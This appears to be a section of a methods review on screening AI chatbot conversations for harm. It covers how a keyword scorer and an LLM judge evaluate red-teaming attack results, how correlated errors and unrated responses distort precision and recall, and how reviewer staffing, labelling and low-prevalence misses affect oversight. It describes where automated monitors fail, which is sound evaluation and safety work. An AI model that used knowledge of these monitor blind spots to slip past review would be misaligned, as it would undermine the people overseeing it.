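Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, work through a case from security testing. Testers attack a chatbot thousands of times to see whether it will produce harmful output, and a program decides which attacks succeeded. The team's own tool, a simple scorer that looks for telltale wording, reported many successes, but most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. The researchers assume that 5% of attacks succeed, and that a scorer of this kind catches 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones.

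Out of 1,000 attacks, the scorer flags 330, of which 45 are real successes, so precision is 0.14. A second model then judges only those 330. If it recognises 85% of the real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest, 67 flags remain, 38 of them real, and precision rises to 0.57. People then have about a fifth as many flags to check, but the second model misses seven real successes. These figures are calculated from plausible error rates, not measured.

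### When both stages make the same mistakes

Noumi and colleagues warn that the gain shrinks as the judge's errors become more like the scorer's, and disappears when they are identical. To see how quickly it shrinks, suppose the judge repeats the scorer's verdict in some share of cases and judges the rest independently.

| Share of cases in which the judge repeats the scorer | Judge's likelihood ratio | Final precision | Final recall |
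|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5 | 57% | 77% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 42% | 78% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 28% | 81% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 19% | 85% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 14% | 90% |

If the judge repeats the scorer's verdict in only 10% of cases, precision falls by 15 percentage points. The judge reads only what the scorer has flagged, so each repeated verdict on a failed attack is a false alarm. The judge's false-positive rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The rate rises by a larger factor when the judge is more accurate. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations when it judges independently, and repeats the scorer in 1% of cases, has an overall false-positive rate of about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

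When the two stages make the same errors, precision suffers but recall benefits. If both miss the same harmful conversations, the second stage loses few that the screener kept. The ideal pair would therefore miss the same harmful conversations and raise false alarms on different harmless ones, but a team can't choose one kind of overlap without the other.

Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second stage differ meaningfully from the first, for example by using a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. They call two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Pairing Claude Haiku with Claude Opus only partly follows this advice, because they are different models from the same company, Anthropic.

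This problem may be smaller for screeners that default to review. Many of the conversations they pass on are just unclear, and a second stage with better instructions can resolve them. A screener that requires positive evidence passes on conversations with suspicious features, such as a pet name or talk of being watched, and the same features may mislead the second stage. Nobody has compared the two designs on this point.

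A different error arises when the second stage gives no usable answer. Testing tools often record an attack as failed if the scorer could not evaluate the response, for example because a filter blocked it. If *u*₁ is the share of real successes that the scorer cannot evaluate and *u*₀ the share of failures, then:

observed likelihood ratio = true likelihood ratio × (1 − *u*₁) / (1 − *u*₀)

Noumi and colleagues expect *u*₁ to be the larger, because responses that trigger a block or break off come disproportionately from attacks that were working. A model that rates conversations could likewise refuse to rate the most graphic ones. If it returned no rating for 20% of harmful conversations and a program counted those as harmless, a recall of 95% would fall to 76%. Recording and counting these conversations separately as "could not be rated" would fix this.

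### How many people it takes

For human reviewers, the most useful measure is the number of conversations they have to read for each real case they find:

reviews per true case = pass rate / (prevalence × recall)

The average number of reviews needed to find one true case is one divided by precision. If people read everything the screener in *Who's in Charge?* passed on, they would need about 97 reviews to find each severe case of reality distortion potential. If they read only the conversations Opus then rated severe, they would need about 1.1, at a precision of 91%.

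Some detectors do nearly as badly as that screener even though they look for specific words. The hate patterns in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* had a precision of 1.3%, so reviewers would have to check about 77 matches per true case. That estimate is uncertain because the audit covered at most 80 matches per category, so 1.3% probably means a single correct match. The true number of reviews could be anywhere from 15 to about 3,000. Across all categories, about 40% of the matches that the audit could verify were correct, or 2.5 reviews per true case.

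The staff needed also depends on reading time:

staff = conversations per week × pass rate × minutes per conversation / 2,400

The 2,400 is the number of minutes in a 40-hour week. The table applies this to a team that receives a sample as large as the one in *Who's in Charge?* every week. (Anthropic does not let people read these conversations, so the numbers only illustrate the scale.)

| What people read | Conversations | Staff at 1 minute each | Staff at 5 minutes each |
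|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 1,499,397 | 625 | 3,124 |
| What the screener passes on | 110,233 | 46 | 230 |
| What Opus rates severe for reality distortion | 1,140 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

A second reader for each conversation would double these numbers. Five minutes may also be too little, because the conversations that matter can be very long. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations in the groups where Claude confirmed stories of persecution typically ran to 30–50 exchanges or more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. A team that plans staffing from the average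 length of all conversations will probably hire too few people, because the screener selects for length along with harm.

Reading only an excerpt saves time but can miss the evidence. The audit in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* showed its judge, a Claude model, only the first 600 characters of each user message. In 13.2% of the sampled messages, the words that triggered the match came after that point, so the judge couldn't see them and the audit underestimated precision.

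### Four uses for a human label

A label can serve four purposes, and each calls for labelling different conversations, though researchers usually discuss a labelling budget as if all labels were alike.

| Purpose | Conversations to label | What the labels reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a case | Those the second stage flags | Whether this conversation is harmful |
| Checking the second stage | A random sample of passed conversations, flagged and unflagged | The second stage's precision and recall on what it receives |
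| Tuning the screener | Known harms, borderline cases and known misses | How to change the instructions or cut-off |
| Auditing exclusions | A random sample of excluded conversations | How many harms the screener lost |

If people judge every conversation that the second stage flags, their labels can be used both to identify harmful conversations and to measure that stage's precision. They learn nothing about the cases it wrongly cleared, because nobody reads the conversations it clears. Testing a screener requires different labels from the ones used to tune it.

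Auditing excluded conversations is the easiest annotation task to neglect, because it is dull and usually turns up nothing, but without it the screener's recall is unknown. Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 conversations that a screener passes on and find 90 harmful ones. Recall is 90% if the excluded conversations contain another 10 harmful ones, but only 9% if they contain another 910. The reviewers' labels would be the same in both cases, so relabelling the passed conversations would not show which is true.

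How a team should divide its human labels between judging cases and auditing depends on the purpose of the study. A team that wants to help individual users has good reason to spend most of its human labels on judging cases, and could have a language model do most of the auditing. A team that wants to estimate prevalence can't skip the audit, and can use Neyman's rule to divide its labels. A team collecting examples for a test set often doesn't need an audit.

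### A benchmark built only from flagged conversations

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected examples for a test set that measures how well language models recognise unsafe conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. They extracted 43,851 conversation snippets from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit between January 2021 and January 2026.

Three language models classified every snippet, and three more classified the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had labeled unsafe. The researchers chose 1,595 snippets that exactly four of the six models had labeled unsafe, because these were more uncertain, and added a sample of 700 that at least five had. One researcher inspected these 2,295 and removed 172 as noise. Of the remaining 2,123, 465 were harmless, so people inspected only about 1.4 snippets for each unsafe one.

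This screening is very efficient, but humans labeled only snippets that most of the models had flagged. The paper doesn't describe any check of the 35,185 snippets that the first three models dropped. If all three tended to miss a subtle kind of manipulation, the benchmark contains few examples of it, and a model that also misses it will still score well. Manipulation was already the models' worst category, and none of the 20 models tested reached 80% precision on it.

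The benchmark is more informative about false alarms. On the 465 harmless snippets, the share wrongly classified as harmful ran from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3, and was 25% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall. These rates are far above the 0.1% assumed for Opus at the start of this section, partly because the harmless snippets had already looked unsafe to several models. A second-stage classifier faces the same kind of material. Its false-positive rate on randomly chosen conversations is therefore a poor guide to its rate after screening. (Opus rated only 1% of the passed conversations severe for reality distortion, so on that scale its rate cannot have been above about 1%.)

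The published false-positive rates do not quite fit the selection the paper describes. If at least four of the six screening models called each snippet unsafe, their rates on the harmless snippets should average at least 67%, but they average 45%. The prompt asked each model for both a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a category of harm, so perhaps the selection used one answer and the published rates used the other.

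The final labels lean towards the models' answers. An annotator first labelled each snippet independently, and these labels agreed only moderately with the most common answer among the 20 models (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it also let these answers influence the labels used to measure the models' accuracy. Anyone checking a second-stage classifier should keep the independent labels and calculate its error rates from those too.

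### An annotator suited to filtering

Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. They defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check the results, people labelled 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. For each code, they took ten messages that Gemini had marked as matches and ten at random. Mixing the two groups gives a misleading picture of recall:

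| Messages | Positive according to people | Found by Gemini | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as matches (280) | 166 | 164 | 98.8% | 65.6% |
| Random (280) | 25 | 19 | 76.0% | 38.8% |
| All 560 together | 191 | 183 | 95.8% | 61.2% |

Recall among the chosen messages is close to 100% almost by construction, because Gemini selected them, so a team that labelled only those messages would have concluded that Gemini missed almost nothing. Only the random messages show how often Gemini misses positives. They suggest it misses about a quarter, but this estimate is based on 25 positives, so the true recall could be anywhere from 55% to 91%.

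Because of the false positives, Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human annotation. The random sample supports using it as a filter more than using it for statistics. Gemini marked 49 of the sample's 280 messages as positive and human annotators marked 25, so uncorrected counts would be about twice too high on average across all codes. The problem can be worse for individual codes. Gemini's agreement with human annotators on whether a chatbot misrepresents its abilities was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08).

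For the two most sensitive codes, suicidal and violent thoughts, the researchers used Gemini as a filter. Two of them read every message it had marked and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, or about 1.2 and 1.6 messages read per confirmed case. They had to read only 214 of nearly 400,000 messages.

Such a short list suggests that the filter was too strict. For codes concerning harm, the team raised the cut-off from seven to nine to maximise precision. A high cut-off makes sense when nobody checks the matches, but here people would read every match and could have removed the extra false alarms. A cut-off of five would have given them more to read and might have caught more disguised statements, since the paper notes that users have many euphemisms for suicide. The 69 confirmed messages are therefore best read as a minimum. Conclusions about how chatbots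 respond to suicidal users, such as that they discouraged self-harm or offered resources in 56.4% of cases, may apply mainly to explicit statements.

### Choosing what to read first

A screener that defaults to REVIEW can easily pass on more conversations than people have time to read. The team must then decide which to read first, and any conversations they don't reach are in effect excluded. A screener that outputs only EXCLUDE or REVIEW doesn't rank the conversations it passes on, so the team must order them using the second-stage classifier or at random.

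The obvious order is by probability of harm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider what a review can achieve. They study chatbot answers that people check before users see them, and propose this score:

review value = probability of an error × ease of correcting it × severity / cost of the review

The same idea applies to finding people in danger. Suppose one conversation has a 60% chance of containing a real threat, but the account is closed and the chance of being able to help is 10%. Another has a 30% chance of containing a real threat, but the user is still online and the chance of being able to help is 80%. If severity and reading time are equal, multiplying the two chances gives scores of 0.06 and 0.24, so the second conversation should be read first even though it is less likely to contain a threat. If it took four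 times as long to read, the two would tie.

Park and colleagues tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Reviewers could check 144 answers, or 20%. Two simple programs ranked the answers, one by estimated probability of error and the other by review value.

| After 144 reviews | Ranked by probability | Ranked by review value |
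|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Severity-weighted share left unreviewed | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, and both rankings found about as many errors as that limit allowed. But a fixed rule could use the available evidence to correct about 102 of the errors found by ranking on review value, compared with 43 of those found by the other ranking.

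The last row shows that ranking by review value left more of the severe errors unread, because the easiest errors to correct were incorrect figures, which the researchers counted as the least severe. Almost all of those were reviewed, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding were. This drawback matters more when screening for harm than for wrong numbers. A team that ranked distressed users this way might deal quickly with simple cases and never reach the complicated ones, which could be the worst.

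The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers set the ease of correction and the severity by hand for each type of error, and no human reviewer took part. When they raised the two values behind ease of correction by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared (88.8% left uncorrected, against 88.1%). The result supports asking what a review can achieve, but a team can't use it to decide how much weight to give the answer.

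A team that also wants a prevalence estimate should set aside part of its reading time for a random sample.

### Reviewers who rarely see the harm

All these calculations treat human labels as correct, but people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

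*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1–30% of images contained a target and searches in which about half did. People distinguished targets from other objects about equally well in both conditions, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Its exact size is uncertain because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, and because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

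Inattention may be another reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The default to review loses some of its benefit if people reading conversations miss rare targets as people searching images do. Even after screening, severe reality distortion potential occurs in about 1% of the passed conversations, the prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets. In the invented corpus with three bands, the default raises the number of harmful conversations in the queue from 70 to 90 but cuts their share from 3.4% to 0.9%. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful ones in the longer queue and 10% in the shorter one, they find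 63 either way, despite 8,000 extra reviews in the longer queue. The 10% is a guess, but the example shows why a lenient screener works better with an accurate classifier between it and the human readers.

Staying attentive is even harder when auditing excluded conversations, because reviewers may read thousands without finding a harmful one. The rule of three assumes that they recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they miss 30% of the harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate of harm rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*, and an audit that needed 36,600 labels would need about 52,300.

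Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to widen a category. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues had people sort items one at a time along a continuous scale. When one category became rarer and people got no feedback on their answers, they began to include items they would earlier have left out. Caruso and colleagues describe feedback as the main difference between the two effects. When people learn after each answer whether they were right, they are repeatedly told that nothing was there and become more reluctant to report a target. Without feedback, they may start to doubt their own idea of what they are looking for. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback usually weakened the reluctance without reversing it.

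Reading conversations for harm resembles both tasks. Finding one desperate remark in 200 messages is a search, so reviewers may miss it. Deciding whether a user's distress is mild or moderate is a judgement along a scale. Reviewers usually make it without feedback, so those who see few serious cases may gradually rate milder ones as serious. None of these experiments used conversations, so the strength of either effect in conversation review is unknown.

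Either effect could distort a comparison, because the screener determines how common harm is in what reviewers read. If a team switches to a stricter screener halfway through a study, harm becomes more common in the reviewers' queue. Their standards may then shift, and the measured rate of harm could change even if users' conversations have not. The team could detect this by including the same conversations in batches from before and after the switch and comparing the labels.

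Attempts to keep people from missing rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe's group tried to reduce these misses, including by having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Searchers found more rare targets only when the group inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

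A team reviewing conversations could mix in known harmful ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. Any extra false alarms are tolerable if a second person checks each flag. The team can also use the known cases to measure the reviewers' recall. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the team can divide the number of other harmful conversations they found by 0.8 to correct for misses, provided the known cases are no easier to spot than the others.
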